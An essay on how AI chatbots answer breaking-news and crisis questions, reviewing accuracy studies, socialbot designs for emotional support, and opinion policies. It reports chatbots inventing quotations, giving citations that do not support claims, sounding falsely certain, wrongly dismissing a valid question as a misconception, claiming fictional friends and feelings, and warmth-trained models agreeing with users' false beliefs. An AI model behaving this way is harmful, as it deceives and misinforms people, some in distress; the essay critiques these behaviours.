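A model that has found the right page can still misreport it. In 8.2% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, the model replaced what the source reported with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Less often, it attached a fact to the wrong person or place (4.5%), confused dates or gave outdated information (1.8%), or omitted an important qualification (1.5%), for instance by describing a proposed law as already in force.

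Some of these errors are debatable. A BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, and the researchers marked the more precise standard figure of 4,096 kilometres as wrong. But preferring a standard figure to the reported one is dangerous when the news differs from what a model would expect. If a ferry normally carries 300 passengers but 180 were reported on board that day, the model should answer 180.

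Conflicting reports are harder to handle, especially when a number keeps changing. In the EBU study, 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The test took place about two months after the earthquake, when the toll was no longer changing from hour to hour, but the early counts were still online and a search could return them alongside later ones. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different dates into a single misleading account.

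To reconcile two death tolls, a model has to work out why they differ rather than choose the higher-ranked page or the larger number. One toll may be older or include missing people, or one may come from a hospital and the other from the government. In the ferry example, the coastguard's count of nine deaths and a newspaper's count of 14 could both be accurate reports of what each source knew.

Old pages can also mislead when no other result contradicts them. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. It told a Canadian journalist that NATO had 30 members, citing a 2023 story that was correct at the time. In both cases the model repeated the page accurately but did not account for its date.

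### Writing the reply and citing sources

Participants in the EBU study repeatedly complained that chatbots sounded too certain. One BBC journalist observed that Gemini filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would have said that nobody yet knew. Perplexity found nothing about the alleged Musk salute on the website of GPB, the Georgian broadcaster, and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not made one. In breaking news, most outlets have not yet covered most details, so a chatbot that reasoned this way would mistake missing coverage for a denial.

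Direct quotations carry an added risk because readers expect quoted words to be exact. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently invented two quotations and rewrote a third. An invented statement by the police or a bereaved family could do much more damage.

Links do not guarantee accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues tested six models and found no statistically significant relationship between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third.

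In the EBU study, Yle's journalists described many links as "ceremonial citations" that suggested thorough research but did not support the claims beside them. Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to it. The broadcasters may have encouraged this by starting each question by asking for their own material where possible, a request Gemini seems to have met only by naming them.

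Few readers will find these faults. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, and Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Links are still useful because they let journalists and researchers audit the answers. But most users will see only the text, so the text has to name the source and make clear how certain the information is.

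### Questions with a false premise

Suzgun and colleagues also tested how models handle questions that contain a mistake. For four days they altered one detail in each English question and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". Four models each answered 100 of these questions.

One question asked what percentage of the policy proposals in Project 2025 the White House had started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that published them. The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that finds the article and selects 53%, which was one of the options, wrongly treats the figure as the Heritage Foundation's. The only answer scored as correct was "Insufficient information to answer".

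The four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but their accuracy fell sharply on questions altered to include a false premise. The table gives their results on the altered questions and how often each model explicitly pointed out or corrected the false premise.

| Model | Correct answer (%) | Flagged the false premise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 80 |
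| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 36 |

The scoring makes some of these results look worse than they are. In conversation, the most useful reply to the Project 2025 question would be that the figure is 53% and comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the test did not offer that option. A model that noticed the mistake but chose 53% as the closest answer would have failed, which may be one reason Claude scored only 46% despite flagging so many false premises. GPT-5's result is harder to excuse, because it accepted the false premise in 64% of cases.

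The questions were also deliberately misleading, so the scores do not measure how often chatbots fail in everyday use. The test also cannot detect when a chatbot wrongly rejects valid questions, because a useless system that rejected every question would score 100% on the altered set. Gemini made this error in the EBU study when Portuguese journalists asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It called the idea a misconception and suggested that the journalists might have been thinking of science fiction, but two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

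Chatbots did much better with the false premises in the test by NPR and NewsGuard. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. According to Abu-Fadel, every chatbot caught the falsehood, probably because the story was prominent and a search would find reports that directly contradicted it. Nobody publishes a correction when one user credits a percentage to the wrong think tank, so to catch that mistake a chatbot has to compare each part of the question with the source.

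### Why the two main studies look so different

Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots get the news right more than 90% of the time, while the EBU found serious flaws in nearly half of their answers. The results differ mostly because the studies graded different things. Suzgun and colleagues checked one fact per question, whereas the EBU's journalists checked everything in the answer, including the links. An answer with the right death toll could therefore still fail the EBU's review because its source did not support the figure.

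On accuracy alone, the results are much closer. The EBU found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. Suzgun and colleagues found error rates of 12% with answer options and about 30% without them. These comparisons are inexact because the questions were so different. The questions from the BBC articles asked for obscure details of that day's news, whereas most of the EBU's concerned well-known stories. The EBU had to choose its questions well in advance and acknowledges that this left out many fast-moving stories, which are hardest for chatbots.

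The studies also differed in grading, with software matching the chosen option against an answer key in one and journalists using their judgement in the other. Journalists can catch misleading emphasis that an answer key would miss, but they are less consistent. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the German broadcaster's journalists found notable flaws in 53% of answers, compared with 45% across the study. Broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome because they are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their work. CBC/Radio-Canada, one of the participants, is suing OpenAI. Hiding the chatbots' names prevented favouritism between products but could not remove a general scepticism about AI.

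The studies also tested different products, about eight months apart. The EBU used free versions from mid-2025, including ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on 2.5 Flash. Suzgun and colleagues mostly used newer, stronger models. The closest they tested to the free ChatGPT of 2025 was GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and it scored lowest, at 69%. Neither study graded human-written news by the same method, so neither can show whether chatbots make more mistakes than the articles they draw on.

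### Repeats and newer tests

The EBU study partly repeated a BBC test of the same four chatbots from December 2024. That test found significant issues in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the BBC's share of the 2025 study. Serious accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on that measure. The comparison may understate progress, because the BBC used paid versions of some of the chatbots in the first round and free versions of all of them in the second. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

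Suzgun and colleagues repeated their work on a small scale on 6 April 2026. With answer options, the six systems scored 86.9%, close to their February average of 88.1%. The February result was therefore probably not peculiar to those two weeks, though a single day is limited evidence. All six models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Full Fact's trial, which began in February 2026, included a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five months the charity recorded 39 major errors by Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It does not say how many answers it checked, so there is no error rate to compare with those in the other studies. Its questions were also unusually hard, because many concerned fake or mislabelled images that nobody had yet debunked.

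OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's use of their APIs, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. OpenAI added that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Full Fact's articles were available to search by then, so Google's retest does not show what a user would have seen when the claims first spread.

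### What a good answer contains

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sets out four requirements for answers to news questions: accuracy, adequate context, a clear separation of opinion from fact, and sources that support the claims. Under the toolkit, context includes an honest statement of uncertainty. For breaking news, these requirements imply that an answer should give the time of the latest report, attribute each claim to whoever confirmed it, list what is still unknown, and link to pages that contain the facts.

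For the ferry, a poor reply would be "Fourteen people died in the accident." A better one would be: "As of 3:40 p.m., the coastguard has confirmed nine deaths and says 11 people are missing. A local newspaper reports 14 deaths, citing an unnamed hospital worker, but the coastguard has not confirmed this. Investigators have not announced a cause."

The time given in an answer should be when the source report was published, not when the chatbot replied. If the chatbot answers at 3:40 p.m. from an article published at 11 a.m., the user needs to know that the information is more than four hours old. A stated time also helps someone who rereads the conversation that evening and might otherwise take the death toll as final.

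Naming who confirmed each figure lets the user judge between conflicting figures. It also guards against false corroboration. Five websites may all report 14 deaths because they copied the same newspaper, whose only source was an anonymous hospital worker, and a model that counts pages would treat that worker as five sources. Saying that the cause is not yet known discourages both the user and the model from guessing.

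Each link should appear next to the claim it supports and lead to the specific page. A long list at the end is much less helpful. In an answer about the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity gave Norwegian journalists 19 links but referred to only three of them.

The same principles apply when the question contains an error or the search finds nothing. If the user asks why 14 people died in a ferry sinking, the reply should begin by saying that the coastguard has confirmed only nine deaths. If the search finds no report of a sinking, the chatbot should say so, but not conclude that the ferry is safe.

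## Responding first to how the user is affected

The third main approach to a crisis is to attend to the user first and offer information afterwards. A dated, sourced answer about a ferry accident helps a user who wants to know what happened much more than one who types "My brother takes that ferry to work and I can't stop shaking."

### The case for listening first

People living through a long crisis rarely lack news. By April 2020, most Americans had been hearing about the coronavirus for weeks. A chatbot that read out the latest case count told them little, and company was harder to find than news. *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*, an article on the trade site Voicebot, describes users who were at home more, often alone, and happy to have a socialbot that seemed like a real person.

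The Emory University students who built Emora based their design on this approach. In *Emory students win Amazon's Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence 'social companion'* (Clark, 2020), team leader Sarah Fillwock says that most people "were not seeking objective information about the coronavirus". She says users responded much better to questions about how they and those around them were coping. The team also drew on earlier research that found people mostly talk to each other about personal information, opinions and experiences.

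Rival teams made similar observations. *Audrey* (Hong, Liang and colleagues, 2020), on the University of Michigan's socialbot, reports that users were generally not interested in coronavirus news, even though the team had selected only positive stories. *DREAM technical report for the Alexa Prize 2019* (Kuratov, Yusupov and colleagues), on the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology's bot, lists "Facts are not engaging" among the lessons learned.

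However, all these users had asked Alexa for a chat. Someone who only wanted the number of cases in Ohio could ask Alexa directly, without going through a socialbot. The teams' experience may therefore not apply to someone who types a question into ChatGPT during a flood.

### Emora and Chirpy Cardinal

The first- and second-place teams in the 2020 contest both put users' feelings ahead of facts, but they disagreed about who should bring up the virus.

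Emora raised the COVID-19 pandemic at the start of the conversation. Its team wrote two versions of this opening. One gave confirmed cases and death rates for particular regions, which the team updated from Johns Hopkins University's daily reports. The other asked how the pandemic was changing the user's life.

*Emora* includes a sample conversation in the second style, which the team simulated from exchanges with real users. The bot remarks that people find it strange to live with the virus and asks, "Has your life changed much?" The user's school has moved online, so the bot asks whether they like the classes. They don't. The bot sympathises, mentions videos of zoo animals roaming outside their cages, and tells the user that the virus won't last forever and that they should stay positive. When the user says they are stressed and having trouble buying groceries, the bot agrees that this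 is tough, jokes about the demand for toilet paper, and asks what they did that day.

A state machine produced these replies. Each state represents a point in the conversation, and the user's words determine which state comes next. When the user mentioned online classes, the program saved its place in the COVID-19 conversation, followed the side topic, and then returned. It also recorded that the user was a student so that it could ask about school later. The team wrote most of the replies as templates, which gave them close control over what Emora said on a sensitive subject.

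Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal never introduced the virus, because its designers wanted to be mindful of the stress people were under. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, describe what happened once a user mentioned it:

1. The bot gave a comforting message that acknowledged the emotional effect of the pandemic.
2. It offered news and read out up to four updates if the user wanted them.
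3. It asked an uplifting, open-ended question.
4. A language model, GPT-2, wrote a response to the user's answer.
5. A scripted line moved the conversation on to films.

In one example, the user declines the news because they are exhausted from hearing it constantly. The bot says the situation has been stressful for many people, suggests remembering small good things, and asks for something nice that happened in April. The user says they had a birthday, and the bot asks if it was fun.

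The team deliberately kept GPT-2's role short because most of its conversations stopped making sense after a few turns. They had trained it further on conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds with sympathy. For each turn, the system generated 20 possible replies and usually chose one that contained a question. If fewer than a third contained a question, the system ended the discussion, on the assumption that the model had no good question to ask. Even so, the model asked for information the user had already given, made unfounded assumptions about them, and gave bland replies to short answers. A user who had just described a parent's illness could easily have received a question that made no sense, so it was safer to begin and end with lines that people had written.

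Emora's approach reaches people who would like to talk about the crisis but would not bring it up with a machine. It also imposes the subject on users who came to get away from it. Chirpy Cardinal let users decide whether to raise the subject, at the risk of sounding oblivious to the crisis. The two bots' ratings do not show that either policy is better. Emora averaged 3.61 out of 5 over the last week of the semifinals, while Paranjape and colleagues report a rating of 3.6 for Chirpy Cardinal at the end of the competition.

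### How other teams handled the virus

DREAM offered more information than Chirpy Cardinal. According to Kuratov and colleagues, its coronavirus component gave the number of cases and deaths in different places, along with scripted facts and recommendations from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also used a classifier that sorted the user's words into six emotions or a neutral category. A separate component responded to negative emotions by asking the user to calm down, telling a joke, cheering them up or giving advice.

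The classifier worked from a transcript, so it received the same text whether a user said "I'm fine" cheerfully or in a trembling voice. The team concluded that a socialbot cannot easily act as a good listener.

Gunrock 2.0, a chatbot from the University of California, Davis, held a separate conversation about the virus before presenting any news on it. *Gunrock 2.0* (Liang, Chau and colleagues, 2020) also describes a "comfort" component for users who said they were having a hard time. It had specific acknowledgements for loneliness, worry and sickness, listened for several turns, and then offered something funny, such as a joke.

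Audrey tried to lift the mood by taking most of its trending stories from a section of Reddit devoted to uplifting news. In one sample exchange, it asks whether the user has heard that the actor John Krasinski is hosting a virtual prom for students who missed theirs. This avoided frightening people, but nearly all the stories had some connection to COVID-19, so users who were tired of the subject still heard about it.

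### What the user ratings can show

Emory's team ran an A/B test of its two openings over three days in early April 2020. Half the users heard the factual opening and half heard the one about their own lives, while the rest of the system stayed the same. The average rating was 3.59 for the factual opening and 3.73 for the other.

The difference of 0.14 is small, about what would result if one user in seven gave one point more. *Emora* reports it as significant at p < 0.10, meaning that if users liked the two openings equally, a gap this large would appear by chance less than one time in ten. Many researchers require less than one in twenty, so the result is suggestive, and a longer test could have settled whether users preferred one opening.

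Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the openings differed in several ways. One gave figures, while the other asked an easy question. Users may have preferred being asked a question to being given information, whether or not they felt comforted. A factual opening that also invited a reply ("Would you like the figures for your state?") might have done as well.

Both versions also opened with COVID-19, so the test doesn't help decide whether a bot should raise the subject. Testing that would require a third group whose conversations opened with something else. Emora's ratings did rise while it opened with the virus, but the team was changing other parts of the system at the same time and acknowledges that this was not a rigorous test.

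The ratings also measured only how users felt about speaking to the bot again, which is closer to liking than to wellbeing. A person can enjoy a conversation and be just as anxious an hour later, or dislike hearing the local death rate and still make a better decision because of it. Fillwock went further than the data when she told Voicebot that the test gave some evidence that social agents could be helpful "in times of turmoil". The test showed that users probably liked one opening slightly more, but it didn't measure whether they felt less lonely or understood the virus better.

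The Stanford evidence comes from a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Paranjape and colleagues related each conversation's rating to the number of turns each component supplied. More turns from the coronavirus component had a statistically significant association with higher ratings.

This association does not show that the component raised the ratings. Only users who mentioned the virus reached it, and they may have been more talkative or more willing to confide in a machine. Users may also have been rewarding well-written, coherent replies on any subject. Among the components for general conversation, those with more scripted content, including ones about films, had stronger positive associations with ratings than those with less. The coronavirus component also combined comfort, news and a cheerful question, and the analysis does not separate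 their effects. The team could have tested the component's contribution by switching it off at random for half of the users who brought up the virus.

Emora won the contest with an average score of 3.81 from the final judges, against 3.17 for Chirpy Cardinal. The judges scored the whole conversation, so the result is only weak evidence of which team handled the pandemic better.

### Invented experience and plain acknowledgement

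When the user in *Emora*'s sample conversation has trouble buying groceries, the bot replies that none of its friends can find necessities such as toilet paper "in stores anywhere". A few turns later it claims to be a student too. Both claims are fictional. The team gave Emora the profile of a student with a dog and an active social life because users liked being able to ask the bot its own questions back.

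One can reasonably defend this by treating Emora as a fictional character whose talk of having friends deceived nobody. Users knew they were talking to Alexa, and few can have believed that it owned a dog.

The defence works better for the dog than for the toilet paper, because a remark about empty shelves is also a claim about the world. In April 2020 people were anxious about shortages and might have acted on the remark, for instance by buying more than they needed. Nothing in the conversation indicated that the bot had no evidence for it. Nobody can check what an invented friend said, which makes inventing one especially bad during a crisis.

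Invented feelings raise a similar problem. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a user says they are a little worried about the coronavirus. Their language model receives the latest figures and replies that the virus has infected more than 1.85 million people and "scares me a lot". The paper presents this as a correct rephrasing of the information, which is true except for the invented fear. The reply gives a worried person an alarming number and then adds to the alarm. The team did use a filter on another of its models to remove lines implying a human life, such as one about eating at home with a wife.

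Suppose a user says, "The shops keep running out of food and it's stressing me out." A reply based on invented experience would be:

"Same here! My friends and I tried three supermarkets yesterday and there was no pasta anywhere. It's driving me crazy."

A plain acknowledgement would be:

"That sounds stressful, especially if you keep making the trip for nothing. Are you short of anything you need today? I can check which shops near you deliver."

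The second reply is still warm, but every statement in it is true when a machine says it. It describes the user's situation and makes an offer that a chatbot with live search can fulfil. Unlike the first reply, it also lets the chatbot find out whether the user is merely annoyed or has nothing to eat. A designer can check any sympathetic line by asking whether it depends on a life, body or memory that the system lacks.

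Stanford's team tested whether a bot's invented feelings encourage people to open up. Its chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, asked users how they were feeling, and the team varied the sentence before the question. In one version the bot said it had been feeling down, in another it said many people had been, and other versions were positive. In some versions the bot added a story, such as missing its friends and finding it hard to focus. The team then measured the length of the user's answer.

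According to Paranjape and colleagues, users gave the shortest answers when the bot said only that it wanted to check in. They wrote more when the bot mentioned negative feelings than when it mentioned positive ones, perhaps because an admission of difficulty made it easier to answer honestly. Their answers were longer when the bot attributed negative feelings to other people than when it attributed them to itself. When the bot did describe negative feelings as its own, adding an invented story made the answers longer.

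A more honest option is for the bot to say "A lot of people are finding this hard", which can be true and drew longer answers from users than a bare claim that the bot was sad. The invented stories also had an effect, so dropping them may make answers shorter. But the length of an answer is weak evidence of benefit. In the same project, ratings rose with the average length of the user's replies only up to about 12 characters and then fell, partly because the bot handled long answers badly.

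### Sympathy from a known machine

Language models now write sympathetic messages far more fluently than the bots of 2020. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text. But they rate a message as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it than when they believe a person did.

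*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the second effect by keeping the words the same and changing the supposed author. Hebrew University's announcement of the paper (2025) describes nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who rated AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. The effect held for different language models, message lengths and delays before the reply.

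The penalty came mainly from responses that emphasised shared emotion and care, which suggests that a chatbot's ratings suffer more when it claims to feel what the user feels than when it shows that it has understood the problem. Ratings also fell when participants suspected, without being told, that an AI had helped to write a message from a human. A company therefore cannot count on avoiding the penalty by being vague about who wrote the words, and trying to do so would be dishonest.

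Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. The 2026 review reports that this preference persists even when the human takes longer to reply.

These experiments compare a machine with a person, but a chatbot's designer usually chooses between a machine that acknowledges the user's fear and one that ignores it. Sympathy from a chatbot can be worth less than sympathy from a friend and still be better than none, particularly when the friend is asleep. Some psychologists add that people sympathize more readily with those they love than with strangers, while a machine does not tire. Emora's A/B test is closer to the designer's choice, because all its users knew they were talking to a machine. It suggests that they slightly preferred being asked about their lives.

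The preference for humans does support the Emora team's decision to include material encouraging users to stay in touch with their families. In the sample conversation, the bot tells the user that it is good to hear they called their mother. A chatbot that asks "Is there someone you could ring tonight?" directs the user towards the support that most people say they want.

### Vanderbilt's message after a shooting

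People can be upset to learn that a machine wrote a message they expected to come from a person. One early case followed the killing of three students by a gunman at Michigan State University in February 2023. A few days later, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the attack, urging them to look after one another. The office disclosed at the bottom that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students were angry that it had used a machine to write about caring for each other, and the office apologised.

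The message was conventional, similar to ones that people write at many universities. Readers objected to the lack of effort behind it. A letter of condolence matters partly because someone took the time to think about the recipient, and students learned from the note that no one had done this, or at least not in the way they had assumed. The later experiments would lead us to expect this reaction, because the message consisted almost entirely of expressions of care.

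The office was at least honest. Leaving out the note would probably have prevented the complaints, but the office would have gained its students' trust by misleading them. Anat Perry, one of the researchers behind the Hebrew University experiments, argues in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that as people come to assume every message is AI-generated, words risk "feeling hollow" even when a person wrote them.

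The Vanderbilt case is a stronger warning to institutions than to chatbot designers, because the students thought they were hearing from members of their own university, while someone who confides in a chatbot has chosen to talk to software. But the case does apply to one common request, in which a manager asks a chatbot to write to staff after a colleague's death. The chatbot could begin by asking what the manager remembers about the person, so that the message contains something only the manager could have supplied.

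### When warmth lowers accuracy

Socialbots in 2020 mostly used separate components to express warmth and to supply facts. A scripted line of comfort could be clumsy, but it didn't change the case count that another component retrieved. A modern language model produces tone and content together, so training that changes one can change the other.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to write in a warmer style and compared them with the originals. The warm versions made more errors on factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

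In emergencies, people often express fear and describe a dangerous mistake in the same message. Suppose there is a chemical leak, and a parent writes, "I'm terrified, but I've opened all the windows so the children can breathe." A chatbot that tends strongly to reassure might praise the parent for acting quickly. If the fire service has told residents to stay inside with the windows shut, that praise could lead the parent to leave them open, and someone could be injured. A better reply would be, "Please close the windows now. The fire service is telling everyone in the area to keep them shut. I know this is frightening, and you're trying to protect them. Is anyone coughing or having trouble breathing?"

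The correction comes first because it is urgent, and the sympathy is for the parent's motive, not the mistake. The experiment changed the models through training, so it does not imply that adding a kind sentence always makes an answer less accurate. It does mean that a company should test its chatbot's accuracy on frightened and unhappy messages as well as neutral ones, because a model that rejects a rumour in a calm question may accept it from someone who is upset.

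### False cheer, assumed distress and prolonged bad news

The 2020 chatbots were quick to cheer users up. Emora told its user that the virus would not last forever and that they should stay positive. In the team's sample conversation, the user replies that they will try, but that it is pretty stressful. DREAM and Gunrock 2.0 had jokes ready. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a user is sad about doing poorly in an exam, and Audrey tells them to keep working hard and says "you'll be fine".

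A chatbot cannot know that things will get better. Promising that they will is harmless after a failed exam, but to someone whose father is on a ventilator it may suggest that the chatbot has not understood. Chirpy Cardinal's experiment also gives a practical reason for restraint, since users said less after a positive opening than after a negative one. Optimism did not undo this effect when it followed an acknowledgement of difficulty, so the order matters. The wording matters too, because "He'll pull through" is a prediction, while "I hope he improves" only expresses a wish.

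Designers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that everyone is suffering. Some people found lockdown dull or even pleasant, and some who ask about an earthquake are doing homework. A chatbot that begins with "This must be so hard for you" is telling these users what they feel. Asking a distressed person to calm down, as DREAM could, is worse, because it treats the emotion as the problem. Emora's opening question, "Has your life changed much?", was better in this respect because a user could answer "not really" and move on.

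Users do not always welcome more personal questions either. In late March and early April 2020, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned users to hear questions that grew steadily more personal or the same questions in random order. The first group gave an average rating of 3.20, and the second gave 3.32. The team suspected that the personal questions often came when they did not fit the conversation. The test was not about the virus, but it is a reason not to assume that more personal questions always improve a conversation.

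A sympathetic conversation can also keep someone on a frightening subject for too long. In a later three-day test, Audrey changed the subject with either trending news, nearly all of it connected to COVID-19, or ordinary follow-up questions. Conversations with the news lasted 224 seconds on average, against a reported 151 seconds without it. The second figure may be a misprint, because it falls outside its own stated interval of 110 to 132 seconds, but the news conversations were clearly longer. Ratings for the two kinds of conversation were almost the same, at 3.28 and 3.25.

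Users in this test showed no sign of liking the longer conversations better, and Hong and colleagues found that they had little interest in the crisis. A company that judged its chatbot by conversation length would still conclude that it should talk about the crisis more. Chirpy Cardinal's limit of four optional updates is a simple protection against saying too much about it. The scripted move to films also gave tired users a way out without having to ask for one, though it may seem abrupt.

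Returning to a saved topic, as Emora did, requires similar care. A user who has moved from the virus to their online classes may have been trying to avoid talking about the virus. Emora let saved topics expire after a set number of turns. A modern chatbot can ask whether the user wants to go back.

### When information should come first

Emora's sample conversation shows a weakness in putting feelings first. The user had a practical problem with groceries, and the bot responded with sympathy and a joke. It never asked whether they had enough to eat or mentioned anywhere they could get help. Many worries in a crisis are practical, and the most comforting response is to help solve the problem.

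A small Polish study suggests that information can also make people more willing to accept emotional support. *Tell Me How You Feel* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Warpechowski and colleagues, 2022) tested Rita, a voice and touchscreen chatbot for older people isolated by the pandemic. One part gave verified facts about COVID-19 and corrected common myths, another let users pick their emotions from a coloured wheel, and a third led them through exercises from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to notice distressing thoughts without being controlled by them.

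The researchers called their results surprising. They concluded that the information was essential, because users who found it credible learned to trust the bot and were then ready to try the exercises. Participants judged the facts by comparing them with what they already knew. Some found the therapy itself relaxing, while others found it worthless.

The study had only ten participants, all friends or relatives of the research team, and each session lasted about 28 minutes. Nobody tried the exercises without the information, so the claim that information was essential is an interpretation of the interviews. Still, people may plausibly trust a chatbot more with their fears once it has given them correct information they can check. The claim also fits the Emory result better than it first appears to, because Emora's users wanted company, while Rita's had come to complete a set of tasks that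 included finding information.

The user's last message is usually the best guide to whether a reply should begin with sympathy or information. "Is the water safe to drink?" needs an answer in the first sentence, even if the person is very frightened. "I can't sleep because of all this" calls for sympathy rather than statistics. The user whose brother takes the ferry needs both sympathy and information, and a good reply can be short: "That's frightening. Have you been able to reach him? The coastguard hasn't released any names yet, but it has opened a phone line for relatives, and I can give you the number."

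## Whether a chatbot should offer opinions on a crisis

A user who has received the facts and some sympathy may still want the chatbot's opinion. They may ask whether closing the schools was right, or whether the government is to blame for a flood. Live search can settle a death toll, but neither search nor sympathy can settle questions like these, so the designer has to decide whether the chatbot should have a view.

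### Three positions on opinions

One argument for giving a chatbot opinions is that people exchange views as well as facts in ordinary conversation, and a partner who answers every question with "some think this, others think that" soon becomes tedious. Paranjape and colleagues, who built Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, regard swapping opinions as central to small talk. They wanted their bot to have opinions so that it would have a stronger personality and seem more relatable.

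A more serious argument for offering opinions concerns honesty. A model's training affects which facts it mentions first and which words it chooses, so a chatbot that claims to have no view may still lean to one side. If it states its opinion openly, users can allow for that bias and argue with the opinion. Someone who asks for a judgement may also learn more from a well-defended one than from a list of other people's opinions.

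Other designers would let a chatbot give opinions on harmless subjects, but not on a lockdown or a killing. A chatbot that says it dislikes cats or prefers Fridays to Mondays is more enjoyable to talk to, and telling ten million people the same joke about cats does no harm. Designers can also check a small set of harmless opinions in advance.

The remaining position is that a chatbot should describe the range of views on contested questions and state settled facts plainly. Two people can agree about what a lockdown did and still disagree about whether it was right, because one gives more weight to liberty and the other to safety. A technology company has no special authority to choose between them, and its chatbot is not affected by the result. This neutrality does not extend to settled facts, because a chatbot that says "views differ" about whether a shooting took place is misinforming its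 users.

### Chirpy Cardinal's approved opinions

Chirpy Cardinal offered opinions only on harmless subjects. To find these opinions, the Stanford team searched Twitter for posts in which people gave a reason for loving or hating something. They collected 900,000 tweets and approved 1,012 reasons by hand, on 109 popular topics including animals, foods, films and days of the week. They left out controversial subjects and checked that even the negative reasons were good-natured.

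When a user mentioned an approved topic, the bot asked whether they liked it and then agreed or disagreed. In the team's sample conversation, the user loves cats. The bot says it isn't a big fan because cats don't respect its personal space, and asks what the user likes about them. The user says they are fluffy, and the bot says that purring is a point in their favour. The team designed the bot to move on to a related topic and agree with the user about it, whether or not it had disagreed about the first. If the user's replies became very short, the bot dropped the subject.

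Paranjape and colleagues divided users among three ways of responding to their opinions and then asked whether they would like to continue sharing opinions.

| What the bot did | Share of traffic | Users who wanted to continue | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agreed with the user | 50% | 59% | ±0.9 |
| Asked for the user's reason, then disagreed and gave its own | 30% | 59% | ±1.3 |
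| Disagreed at once, then came round to the user's view | 20% | 53% | ±3.5 |

Users were as willing to continue the conversation when the bot disagreed with them as when it always agreed, provided it had listened to their reason first. They were less willing when the bot contradicted them immediately and then gave way, although the test cannot separate the effects of the immediate contradiction and the later change of mind.

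### Why these results do not apply to lockdowns or killings

For a chatbot, disagreeing with a user about the pandemic is riskier than disagreeing about cats, because someone who lost a business in a lockdown, or a father to the virus, may hear the disagreement as a judgement on their loss.

Always agreeing with users is harmless when they are discussing pizza but dangerous when they are discussing a crisis. The chatbot would tell one user that a lockdown was tyranny and another that it ended too soon. After a killing, it would agree with a user who thought the victim deserved to die.

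The supporting reasons also differ, since "because they purr" will still be true next year, while "because children don't spread it" is a factual claim that may be false when someone tweets it or that new evidence may overturn a month later. Emora's A/B test also doesn't show whether a chatbot should offer opinions on a crisis, because its opinion-based opening mostly asked about the user's own life.

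A crisis can also make a harmless subject sensitive. Chirpy Cardinal's approved topics included working from home and being sick. A joke about either would offend almost nobody in an ordinary year, but in April 2020 many users had lost jobs they could not do from home, and a user who mentioned being sick might have been afraid of dying. Developers therefore need to recheck their list of safe topics whenever major news breaks.

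### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to present a range of views on contested questions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has told its chatbot Grok to give its own perspective.

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives different instructions for different kinds of question:

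- On factual questions, the model should rely on good evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On matters of taste, it can chat casually and should respect the user's preferences.
- On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
- On fundamental violations of human rights, it should clearly state that they are wrong. The examples are genocide and slavery.

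Anthropic is less detailed on this point. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default that can be changed. The company connects its wider concern about manipulation to "epistemic autonomy", people's capacity to reason for themselves. OpenAI gives a similar reason, that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy.

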